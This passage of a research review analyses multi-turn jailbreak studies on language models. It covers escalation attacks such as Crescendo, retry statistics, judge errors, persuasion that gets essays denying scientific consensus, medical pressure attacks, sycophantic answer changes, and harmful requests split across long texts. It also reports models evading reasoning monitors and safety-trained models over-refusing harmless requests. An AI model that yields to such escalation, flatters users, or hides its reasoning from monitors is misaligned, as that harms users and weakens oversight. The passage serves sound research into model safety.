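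All three judges in the benchmark ran on GPT-4o, so they were not independent. If GPT-4o mistakes a confident but empty reply for a real answer, it may do so under any instructions, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that disagreement between judges does not by itself show which one is mistaken. Human labels would help decide which is right, but the benchmark relies on the judges alone.

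*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human labels, including the method that Weng and colleagues adopted from JailbreakBench, but used a judge model other than GPT-4o. One set contained 330 replies from eight attacks, including Crescendo, and excluded outright refusals. People had labelled 73 of these replies as successes. The JailbreakBench method had 64.7% precision, so about a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. Its published scores correspond to 55 correct successes, 30 false successes and 18 missed successes.

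If the judge saw one reply per request, the formula shows that errors of that size would turn a true rate of 17.6% into a reported rate of about 23%, not 86.8%. Either the foot-in-the-door replies are much harder to judge, or requiring unanimity misses many real successes, or the judge had several replies to choose from.

### More attempts, more successes

An attack usually counts as successful if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

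1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, the number Weng and colleagues allowed, is 14% (1 − 0.95³). That chance rises to 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty, even though the model is no more likely to comply on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

Repeating plain requests shows how large this effect can be. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without any attack. They used a judge model to score how specific and convincing the replies were. It found no successes when they made each request once, but it found a success for half the requests when they made each one 100 times in separate conversations. With a cruder judge, which counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the success rate over 100 attempts was 100%, though some of the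 replies were incoherent or off topic.

Chouldechova and colleagues reached an 83% success rate on the same model by making 50 attempts at each of 160 requests, using a setting that makes replies unusually varied. That rate was higher than those of most purpose-built attacks in an earlier study. But many of the requests were not very harmful, so the 83% is better evidence about the effect of repetition than about danger.

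Retries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns. In Mu's data, the JailbreakBench method counted 30 of 257 failures as successes, or about 12%. If a conversation produced five such failed replies and the mistakes were independent, the judge would accept at least one of them 46% of the time, and with ten replies, 71% of the time. This could account for much of the gap between the success rate reported by the foot-in-the-door method's own judge and the unanimous rate, although nobody has measured how often it happens.

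Real requests differ in difficulty, which limits what retries can add. If a model always answers 5% of requests and never answers the rest, fifty attempts at each still succeed on only 5%. ActorBreaker's results on GPT-4o fall between this case and fully independent attempts. With the small budget, it made one plan per request and succeeded on 30.8% of requests. If five plans each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. With the large budget and five plans, ActorBreaker reached 64.8%.

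The success rates of Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door method changed by at most 7.5 points with the budget on any of the four models, while the other three methods lost between 12 and 36 points when the budget was smaller. This is partly because ActorBreaker and X-Teaming could abandon a failed conversation and start again with a new plan, and Chain of Attack could keep backtracking. Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door method mostly retried single turns within one conversation, so a larger budget gave them fewer new chances than the others.

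### The effect of escalation after these corrections

With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of requests on GPT-4o and 18.3% on GPT-5. The foot-in-the-door method succeeded on 17.6% and 7.6%, respectively. Measuring how much of this success comes from escalation would also require the success rate for cold requests with the same judges and number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not include that condition, and Weng and colleagues' main results compare their method only with other attacks.

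The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough estimate of the success rate the missing condition would need. If all requests were equally difficult, a cold request that succeeded only 0.8% of the time would reach 7.6% in ten attempts, so ordinary repetition could match the foot-in-the-door method on GPT-5. To match Crescendo on GPT-4o, a cold request would need to succeed about 11% of the time by the same unanimous standard, which is possible but would be surprisingly high for openly harmful requests. Crescendo's result on GPT-4o is therefore the best evidence here that a gradual conversation obtains answers that repetition alone would not.

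Crescendo's success is not good evidence for commitment. The foot-in-the-door method follows the theory more closely, since it plans a series of small increases and has a procedure for making the model's earlier replies more compliant, yet it did much worse than Crescendo. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only the part of Crescendo that writes its messages, success fell substantially. Crescendo writes each message in response to what the model has just said, while the foot-in-the-door method plans its series beforehand.

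A commitment effect should not depend so heavily on whether the next message builds on the content of the last reply. The dependence makes more sense if earlier replies help make the wording of the final request seem innocent. This explanation also fits the finding that Crescendo's harmful replies can look harmless in a model's internal representations. But the methods' messages also differ in other ways, and replacing the whole message-writing component changes all of these at once.

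## Repeating a request after a refusal

Repeating a request after a refusal differs from incremental escalation because the user asks for the same thing each time, and the model has not already granted a smaller request. If one refusal makes the next more likely, repetition should work badly, since each failed attempt adds another refusal to the context. Experience with people suggests the opposite, that they eventually give in to someone who keeps asking.

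Turn-by-turn results can help decide between these expectations. Let F(t) be the share of conversations in which the model has yielded by turn t. The per-turn yielding rate is the share of conversations still refusing before a turn that yield at that turn:

y(t) = (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1)).

If repeating a request weakens the model's refusal, then y(t), the probability that the model complies at turn t after refusing at every earlier turn, should rise as the conversation goes on. If each repetition is only another chance, like asking again in a new conversation, y(t) should stay level. F(t), the probability that the model has complied at least once by turn t, rises in both cases, so a high success rate after several turns does not show that repetition weakened the refusal.

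### Pressing for an essay

Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, had one model press another to write a persuasive essay for one of six theses that contradict scientific or historical consensus: that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that humans are not causing climate change, that vaccines are unsafe, that racial groups differ in innate cognitive ability, and that the Holocaust did not happen. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both roles, for nine pairings. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing and thesis, 540 in total.

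The pressing model had instructions to do more than repeat the request: it was to make a new argument on each of turns two to four, recast the essay as fiction if the refusals continued, and ask for a final version on turn five. A judge model counted a conversation as a success if any of the five replies contained the essay, even if the target model later took it back.

| Turn | Essay produced by this turn | Per-turn yielding rate |
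|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% (16 of the remaining 94) |
| 3 | 26% | 5% (4 of the remaining 78) |
| 4 and 5 together | about 28% | under 3% (2 of the remaining 74) |

In 6% of conversations the model wrote the essay the first time it was asked, so it was not yielding in the ordinary sense. Much of that figure comes from creationism, where the model wrote the essay at turn one in 24% of conversations. The yielding rate was 17% at turn two, when pressure began, and then fell to 5% and to a little over 1% per turn, whereas it would have risen if pressure had steadily worn the model down.

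The yielding rate rose from 6% to 17%, so something about the second turn must have made the essay more likely. If each conversation had its own fixed chance of yielding to each request, the conversations with the highest chance would tend to yield first, and the rate would then stay level or fall. The new argument, the fictional frame or the repetition itself could have caused the rise, but the design does not separate them.

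### Why the rate falls

A falling rate can also arise because the model yields first in the easy cases, as with the teachers who stopped early in Milgram's experiment. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 conversations, the model will never yield, whatever the user does. In the other 300, repeating the request makes the model more likely to yield, and the chance rises from 20% at the first turn to 70% at the fourth.

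| Turn | Chance of yielding in the conversations that can yield | Conversations that yield | Per-turn yielding rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60 | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 120 | 13% |
| 3 | 60% | 72 | 9% |
| 4 | 70% | 34 | 5% |

The overall rate at which the model gives in falls after the second turn because fewer conversations remain in which it can give in, even though it is closer to doing so in each of those than before.

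The essay results show much of this sorting. In 24 of the 54 combinations of pressing model, target model and thesis, none of the ten conversations produced an essay, and in 7 combinations all ten did. By the later turns, the conversations still without an essay must have come largely from those 24 combinations. The pressing model may also have used its strongest arguments early, and on turn five it had no instruction to add an argument.

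The counts are therefore evidence against refusals weakening steadily in every conversation. They aren't enough to determine whether the remaining refusals had become firmer or had been firm from the start. To find out, an experimenter could take one combination in which the model yields about half the time, run it several hundred times and calculate the yielding rate within it. Ten conversations per combination are too few for that.

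About 24% of conversations without a one-sided essay at turn one produced one later. In the Amazon study of five-turn attacks, only 6.6% of conversations that opened with a refusal led to a harmful reply. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first includes conversations where the model wrote a balanced essay instead of refusing. Still, an earlier refusal protected the model less in the essay conversations than in the Amazon study.

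### Where refusals held

The models mostly kept refusing on three of the six theses. In 90 conversations per thesis, they wrote 1 essay denying the Holocaust, 10 against vaccines and 11 on race and cognitive ability, compared with 31 on climate, 49 on the flat Earth and 53 on creationism.

Some of the low counts are due to the model applying pressure rather than its target. Nogueira and colleagues found that Qwen's first message never included a request for the Holocaust essay, and included one for the essay on race in only 13 of 30 conversations. Qwen's conversations still produced 7 essays on race. If all 7 came from those 13 conversations, the success rate there was over 50%, and the target models may be less resistant to writing this essay than 11 in 90 suggests.

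The Holocaust result is firmer. About 55 of Grok and Opus's 60 conversations began with a request for that essay, and none produced it, so the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 5%.

Opus 4.7 gave way most often as a target, in 51% of its conversations, compared with 24% for Qwen and 11% for Grok. On climate, though, it often added a line saying that the essay was one-sided, and it still refused to remove that line after three or four requests. The judge counted these essays as successes. Persistence therefore did not make Opus agreeable in general, even in conversations where the model wrote the essay.

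Nogueira's team expect longer conversations to raise compliance by at most a few percentage points on theses where repeating the request had already led to some compliance, and not at all on the others. They did not test this.

### Patients who push back

A worried patient may not accept a chatbot's refusal to answer a health question. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) took 466 patient questions that a chatbot could answer unsafely and followed each with three more messages. Some follow-ups came from fixed templates that applied emotional and social pressure. Others used the same tactics in the same order, but a model reworded them after each reply. In the strongest version, an attacker model (GPT-4o-mini) chose its tactics freely. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full violation) and counted scores of 3 or more as unsafe.

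| Target model | Follow-up messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed templates | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded templates | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Free choice of tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Free choice of tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

These figures describe each turn separately, so unlike the cumulative essay figures they can fall.

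With free tactics, GPT-4.1-mini gave about 162 unsafe replies at the first turn and about 362 at the second. Even if every conversation that began unsafely stayed unsafe, at least 200 of the other 304 must have turned unsafe at the second turn. That is a per-turn yielding rate of at least 66%, far above the 17% for essays. The share of unsafe replies barely changed after that, so most of the increase came from the first push, as it did with the essays.

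In about a third of the conversations, the first reply was already unsafe, so there was no refusal to overcome. Harmful medical advice is the most useful category for judging whether models stopped refusing, because only 6.1% of first replies in that category were unsafe. By the fourth turn, the share had risen to 61.6%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same rate of unsafe replies as GPT-4.1-mini, but its rate fell to 4.1% instead of rising, so in many conversations it must have withdrawn help that it had offered at first. Sheoran and Hao found that Claude explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies. Claude seems to have treated the earlier pressure as a reason to refuse.

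However, the attacker wrote each message after reading the previous reply, so from the second turn on the two models received different messages. An attacker that keeps failing may write cruder messages, which are easier to refuse. Replaying one fixed set of messages to both models would show how much of the 75-point gap at turn four comes from the models themselves.

It is also hard to tell whether plain repetition was enough. At turn two, 238 of the 466 messages to GPT-4.1-mini (51.1%) restated the request without any particular tactic. Sheoran and Hao treat this share as evidence that restating a request can produce unsafe answers, but it doesn't show how many restatements worked. Even if all 228 other messages had succeeded, at least 134 restatements must have received unsafe replies. However, 162 conversations were already unsafe before any pressure, and those 134 could all have been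 among them. The success rate of restatements that followed a safe reply would be more useful.

### Pressure to change an answer

Much more research covers pressure on a model's answers, where the user insists that the model is wrong. This differs from pressure to drop a refusal because disagreement can be evidence about the answer, especially when the model was unsure, while repeating a harmful request gives no evidence that it is harmless. A model can also return to its first answer later, but it cannot take back a refused essay after writing it for the user.

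The largest of these studies, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. The user then pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided view for three turns, using more direct wording each time. One condition used only this wording, and twelve others put a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal before it.

Among conversations that ended with the model accepting the user's position, the model first accepted it after the first push in 84.0%, after the second in 9.3% and after the third in 6.6%. As a share of all 18,631 conversations counted, that is roughly 11% at the first push and about 1% at each of the next two. The model gave way at some point in 16.5% of conversations but ended with a concession in only 13.2%, so in about one in five of the conversations where it gave way, it had taken the concession back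 by the end.

Yang and colleagues found that fallacies and emotional appeals were no more effective than plain repetition. Models accepted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. The study did not include conversations without any push, so the 15.0% includes any changes models would have made anyway.

The kind of question mattered far more. Models gave up well-established facts 1.3% of the time, but they endorsed the user's plan on personal choices 77.0% of the time. At least 92% of each model's endorsements on personal choices began at the first push, so these questions probably account for much of the 84.0%. On difficult logic puzzles, models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve and 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. In many of those concessions, the model had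 no reliable answer to begin with.

The questions on contested policy come closest to testing refusals, because developers train models to avoid taking sides and the user pressed them to take one. Models gave way at rates ranging from 0.4% for Grok-4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the same kind of trained reluctance can be much weaker in one model than in another.

### Late changes in a clinical test

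*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that the first push has most of the effect. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, multiple-choice clinical cases. When it chose correctly, they sent it the same challenge ten times in a row. Depending on the challenge, GPT-4o changed its answer in 8.3% to 22.7% of conversations, and the average first change came between round 4.5 and round 6. The researchers conclude that continued pressure can gradually weaken a correct decision.

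The averages do not support that conclusion, however. If GPT-4o had the same small chance of changing its answer in every round, the first changes would be spread almost evenly over the ten rounds and average about 5.4. Gradual weakening would raise that average. Four of the five challenges had lower averages, from 4.5 to 5.2. The fifth averaged 5.95, but over only about 21 conversations. An average could also combine very early and very late changes, and counts for each round would show whether this happened.

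Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparison uses similar questions. When the user named a specific wrong answer, as Yang's users did, GPT-4o changed in 16.0% of conversations over ten rounds. At a constant rate, that is 1.7% per round, or about 5% over three rounds. On clinical facts with a single correct value, none of Yang's eight models adopted the wrong answer more than 5.8% of the time after three pushes. So when the user only repeated a wrong answer, the rates over three pushes were similarly low in both studies. Zhu's test had ten rounds instead of three, which left much more time for a late change. (Supporting arguments were far more effective than repetition. A single message with invented clinical reasoning for a wrong answer overturned 31.2% of GPT-4o's correct choices.)

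The studies also counted different things. Yang's timing figures include only concessions that were still there at the end, while Zhu's test counted a first change even if the answer changed again in the next round. This happened often when the user simply disagreed. GPT-4o changed its answer 0.89 times per conversation on average, but only 22.7% of conversations had any change, so those conversations averaged about four. The figure was close to one when the user named an alternative, so GPT-4o seems to have kept its new answer more often when the user had suggested one.

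The two studies mostly agree on how much wording adds to repeated pressure. When the person repeating the challenge claimed to be a physician, GPT-4o changed its answer in under 10% of conversations, less than half the rate for plain disagreement. But in Zhu and colleagues' single-message tests, higher medical rank made advice more persuasive. A claim of status may make an opinion more persuasive when the two are presented together, but have little effect when the same person repeats the claim ten times.

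### The length of a conversation and its content

By its tenth turn, a conversation is longer and may also contain nine more arguments. An experimenter can separate the effect of length from that of the arguments by fixing the number of turns and varying what the user writes. Researchers at Meta did this in *Jagged Judges* (2026), but for verdicts rather than refusals. Nine models judged borderline cases, such as whether a text was toxic or written by an AI, and were then challenged for ten turns.

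Here are the shares of verdicts that had changed after one turn and after ten, for a two-way choice and for a five-point scale.

| Challenge | Two verdicts, turn 1 | Two verdicts, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same mild doubt each time | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| The same invented claim that reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
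| A rotation of scripted challenges | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| New messages from a model that reads the replies | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Repeating the same mild doubt had almost no further effect after the second turn. A persuader that responded to the judge kept changing more verdicts through turn ten. Every conversation had the same number of turns, so length alone cannot explain why the persuader did so much better.

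Follow-up messages seem to help when they answer what the model has just written. Variety alone doesn't explain their effect, since rotating through scripted challenges worked less well than repeating the strongest one word for word. In Sheoran and Hao's test, rewording a fixed sequence of tactics raised unsafe replies at the last turn by only one point, while a free choice of tactics raised them by another 19. Crescendo's advantage over the pre-planned foot-in-the-door method, described in the previous section, follows the same pattern.

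The results with invented reviewers show that wording can matter, contrary to Yang's result. Meta's researchers chose material on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and a claim about other reviewers carries more weight when the model has no firm view. A changed verdict is also a poor proxy for a dropped refusal. Each challenge pushed for the opposite of the first verdict, and when there were only two options, most changes were to the stricter one, such as "unsafe". That may be partly because many verdicts started out lenient, but a model that changes its answer under pressure does not necessarily become more permissive.

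Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides a comparison closer to refusals. At turn two it gave unsafe health replies 28.3% of the time when GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-up, and 49.4% when another copy of Claude did. The number of turns was identical. GPT-4o-mini mostly restated the request, whereas Claude's messages relied more on claims of expertise and medical facts. (Later turns are unusable, because the attacking copy of Claude increasingly refused to write attacks and the software passed its refusals on as if they were the user's messages.)

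The effect of a longer history on its own is less clear. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested five models on worrying prompts after different amounts of the same conversation with a delusional user. Much as in the medical test, the added text had opposite effects in different models. As the history grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more. But the delusions escalated as the conversation went on, so the longer histories were also more alarming.

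Pressure may not always stop working after two or three turns. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports a pilot in which one model tried to shift another's opinion, and the share of successful attempts kept rising as the conversation grew from 8 turns to 64. The pilot covered a single pair of models and measured opinions, so the result may not apply to refusals. Nogueira's expectation about longer conversations is still worth testing, particularly with an attacker that can keep finding new arguments.

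A test that is still missing for refusals would compare three conversations of equal length that end with the same request. In the first, the user repeats the request word for word after each refusal. In the second, the user argues for it. In the third, the user asks once, talks about something neutral for several turns and then asks again. Any rise in compliance that also appeared after neutral talk would come from length or delay, and the difference between arguing and repeating would measure what the arguments add. The neutral turns would need to be chosen carefully, because even a harmless question lowered compliance in Jordan's experiment.

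## Reasoning models tested over whole conversations

Before each reply, a reasoning model can review the conversation and write down what the user has asked for so far and where the requests seem to be heading. This might protect it against incremental escalation, where the latest message often looks innocent and only the direction of the whole conversation shows what the user wants.

There is fairly good evidence that reasoning can reduce harmful answers over several turns, but much less on how often models mention the conversation's trajectory in their reasoning, or whether noticing it makes them refuse. A drop in harmful answers doesn't show that a model noticed the trajectory, because reasoning might help in other ways, for instance by making the model examine the latest message more closely. A model might also notice the trajectory and answer anyway.

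### Single messages and conversations on fifteen models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both authors work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and also ran 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. These are the attack success rates for nine of the models, all tested by May 2026.

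| Model | Single messages | Conversations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
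| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six, four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had rates between 12% and 17% in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations, although it failed on about a third of the single messages. Someone choosing a model by its single-message score could easily pick one that does badly over several turns.

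The last column does not measure the effect of a conversation on a request, though, because many of the single messages were not cold requests. They already contained manipulation, such as paraphrase or impersonation. Cisco's team also selected prompts partly for their high success rates. Amazon's Nova models may have done better in conversations because the single messages happened to exploit their weaknesses.

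Of the five strategies Conley and Chang compared across the models, incremental escalation had the lowest success rate (20.04% of attempts) and role-play the highest (29.89%). If commitment to earlier steps were the main weakness of these models, escalation should have done better than the other multi-turn strategies. But the ranking also depends on how skilfully the attacker carried out each strategy, which made a large difference between Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door method in MT-JailBench.

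The 20% average describes few of the models well. For every strategy, the failure rates of the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.51 percentage points, so at least one model must have failed on about 80% of the escalating attacks. If all the models received the same number of these attacks, the other 14 averaged under 16%.

In a post about the report, Cisco argues that no model is safe over several turns, so protection has to come from outside the model, and then names one of its products. This commercial interest doesn't make the rates wrong, but Cisco chose the prompts and decided what counted as a success, and Conley and Chang did not recheck those labels. Comparing two settings of one model reduces this problem, since any bias in the prompts or labels probably affects both settings.

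### Switching reasoning on

Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of attacks against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47% in conversations and from 34.15% to 23.98% with single messages.

Reasoning apparently helped much more in conversations than on single messages. In conversations, the attack success rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5%, which cut the odds of success roughly tenfold, from about 7.5 to about 0.77. On single messages, the odds fell by a factor of only 1.6. This difference is what one would expect if reasoning helps a model keep track of a conversation, but it is only suggestive because the two tests used different prompts.

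The 45-point fall in conversations is too large to be explained by chance. If the attacks, about 466 in each setting, had all been independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. They were not, because each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. But even if every attack in a conversation had ended the same way, leaving about 97 independent results per setting, the margin would be only about 12 points.

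Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. But they treat the two versions as one model with one setting changed, and if that is right, reasoning is the obvious cause of the difference in their results. They did not repeat the comparison on another model. An attack success rate of 43% is also still high.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025), an earlier study, found a similar difference with another model. In December 2025, Young tested ten models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, using software that runs several adaptive conversations at once and drops the unpromising ones. The attacks succeeded on 42% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. They succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, its reasoning counterpart.

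Young attributes the 55-point difference to reasoning because the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters. But the study lists them as separate models, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. Young also lists Cogito 2.1, another of the ten models, as a reasoning model, and it failed on 96% of requests.

The Kimi comparison also provides little evidence about long conversations. Attacks on the standard version averaged only 1.6 turns, which left little time for a trajectory to develop. The average for the reasoning version was 17.2 turns, but no conversation could last more than five, so that figure must combine turns from several parallel conversations. Including messages in abandoned conversations, the software sent about 13 messages per request to the standard version and 28 to the reasoning version. Much of the difference between the two versions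 may therefore lie in how they respond to a manipulative opening message.

DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. When Young had a second judge model label 500 of the conversations, the two agreed on 78.8%, and DeepSeek was more likely to count a reply as harmful. That probably inflates the success rates somewhat, but it would have to affect the two Kimi models very differently to produce the 55-point gap between them.

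Other studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Young cites one in which reasoning models became safer with reasoning switched off, and another in which attacks succeeded 34.94% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39.14% against a version that didn't reason. In a third, an attack that interfered with the reasoning cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. Young suggests that reasoning helps against general attacks, including those over several turns, but gives attackers who target it directly something more to exploit. This would reconcile most of the results, though none of these studies tested both kinds of attack on the same model with and without reasoning.

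A reasoning model's attack success rate also depends heavily on the test set, so a difference between two studies may have nothing to do with reasoning. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, built partly by training models to write attacks and keeping those that worked. On a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a small reasoning model, the set's success rate was up to 54 points higher than that of the next most effective set, which has 537 conversations.

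### Developers' own results

Developers report some multi-turn tests in system cards, the capability and safety documents they publish with new models. These tests cover newer models than the independent studies do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. When n attempts are allowed, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

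This standard is demanding because a model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time would pass a test of a hundred independent attempts only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models, and that these attackers were quite different from those used in training. The improvement therefore doesn't come just from practice against the same attackers. The card plots the results, but its discussion of them doesn't give the size of the improvement.

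Another OpenAI test comes closer to measuring how a model responds to a conversation's trajectory. It uses sets of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation may. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these sets, and a model can hardly do well on them by judging each message separately. But the gains don't translate directly into a refusal rate, because the right response is often to calm the situation rather than simply refuse.

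OpenAI has published more specific figures for cyber security, reporting that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates are per request, so they don't measure how the models hold up over whole conversations.

Anthropic's cards describe smaller changes. In the card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic reports that the model behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. Opus 5 also gave fewer failed and borderline replies than its predecessor on new multi-turn tests about elections. According to the card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, that model tended to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did, but its overall performance was comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6.

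Sonnet 5 detected users' goals earlier than the older model did, but it was not clearly safer overall. The older model may also have refused in time, but later in the conversation. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the new and old models also differ in their training.

### Harmful intent spread across a long text

A model that reasons about a conversation has to combine information from different places and then recognise that the result is harmful. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this with single messages rather than conversations. They split up each of 100 harmful requests and put its pieces in a single long message, so that the model had to infer what the user wanted.

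The texts came in three lengths. The shortest contained only the pieces and a neutral instruction, while the others added unrelated passages from books to reach 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. As a control, the researchers put the harmful request into the text in one piece. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

Averaged over 15 models, attacks that stated the whole request succeeded 0% of the time in the shortest texts and 5% in the longest. When the request was split into pieces, the rates were 45% and 58%. Longer texts raised the success rate, but most of the increase came from splitting the request.

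GPT-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, correctly worked out 95% to 100% of harmless requests that had been split up in the same way, so the models don't seem to have failed because the puzzle was too hard. In the longest texts, GPT-oss-20b still gave fully harmful answers to 60% of the harmful requests that required the most inference.

More reasoning made a large difference to attack success rates on GPT-oss-120b, a bigger version. These are the rates at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls roughly how much the model writes before answering.

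| Reasoning effort | Shortest texts | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 88% |
| Medium | 9% | 60% |
| High | 8% | 37% |

Going from medium to high effort made almost no difference in the shortest texts, but it removed more than a third of the remaining failures in the longest. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between the two Kimi models, because only the effort setting changed.

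Reasoning alone was not enough to prevent harmful answers. In the longest texts, Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, gave a fully harmful answer 85% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. Gemini 3 Pro also had the second-highest rate in Cisco's conversations. Fu and colleagues also tried extra safety training on a small reasoning model. One method reduced the attack success rate from 66% to 18%, and another reduced it to 45%, but the retrained versions refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, respectively, in a separate test, up from 1.6% before the training.

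Commitment cannot explain these results, because the model had not complied with anything before it read the text. It had to infer the harmful request, and failing to recognise it or to refuse it was enough to produce high failure rates. The same failure could explain many successful gradual conversations, although in a conversation, unlike in Fu's texts, the model replies along the way and may get some warning from earlier messages.

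### What the traces mention

Fu and colleagues also examined the reasoning traces of GPT-oss-20b on texts of 16,000 tokens. They sorted the failures into those where the model did not recognise the request as harmful and those where it warned of harm but complied.

| Reasoning effort | Average trace length | Harm not recognised | Warned but complied | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 72.7% | 20.3% | 7% |
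| Medium | 1,949 characters | 21.7% | 17.7% | 60% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76% |

Most of the improvement came from cases where the model had previously not recognised the harm. But the model often failed even when it did recognise the harm. It had warned of harm in about 22% of its failures at low reasoning effort, and in about 44% at medium and high effort.

The researchers stress that this analysis is observational. More reasoning may also give a model time to correct itself or change how it writes its answer. A model that refuses will usually mention harm in its reasoning trace, if only to explain the decision, so mentions of harm would correlate with refusal even if they had no influence on it.

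In the traces, the model pieced together a harmful request from a single message, which is different from noticing where a conversation is heading. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, the models that named flattery in their reasoning traces were also identifying a persuasion technique, not the direction of a conversation. Jordan found no mention of persuasion in the models' final replies, but a model can consider something in its trace and leave it out of its reply.

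OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6 Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they may not describe ordinary conversations. Still, they make it riskier to assume that a model ignored the conversation's trajectory because its reasoning trace never mentions it.

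### First-person wording in the prompt

A model's reasoning could contain something like a commitment. If the model starts its reasoning by agreeing to help, it may follow through and object late or not at all. In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) present evidence for such an effect, which they attribute to first-person commitments.

However, the researchers wrote these commitments into the prompts instead of having the models make them. They phrased each harmful request in the first person, as if the reader had already taken on the task, and compared this with a third-person description of the same request. All nine reasoning models they tested refused less often with the first-person wording across 520 harmful requests.

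The reasoning also changed. With the third-person wording, the traces averaged 9 steps and the first sign of concern about safety came at step 3. With the first-person wording, they averaged 17 steps and the first sign of concern came at step 9. The longer traces explain only part of that delay, since the concern also moved from a third of the way through the trace to just over half.

Huang and colleagues counted words in the text one model generated. With the first-person wording, refusal phrases fell from about 0.4–0.5% of the text to about 0.01%, but words about ethics and legality stayed about as common. The model evidently kept mentioning the ethical side of the request while refusing much less, similar to how GPT-oss-20b gave warnings before complying.

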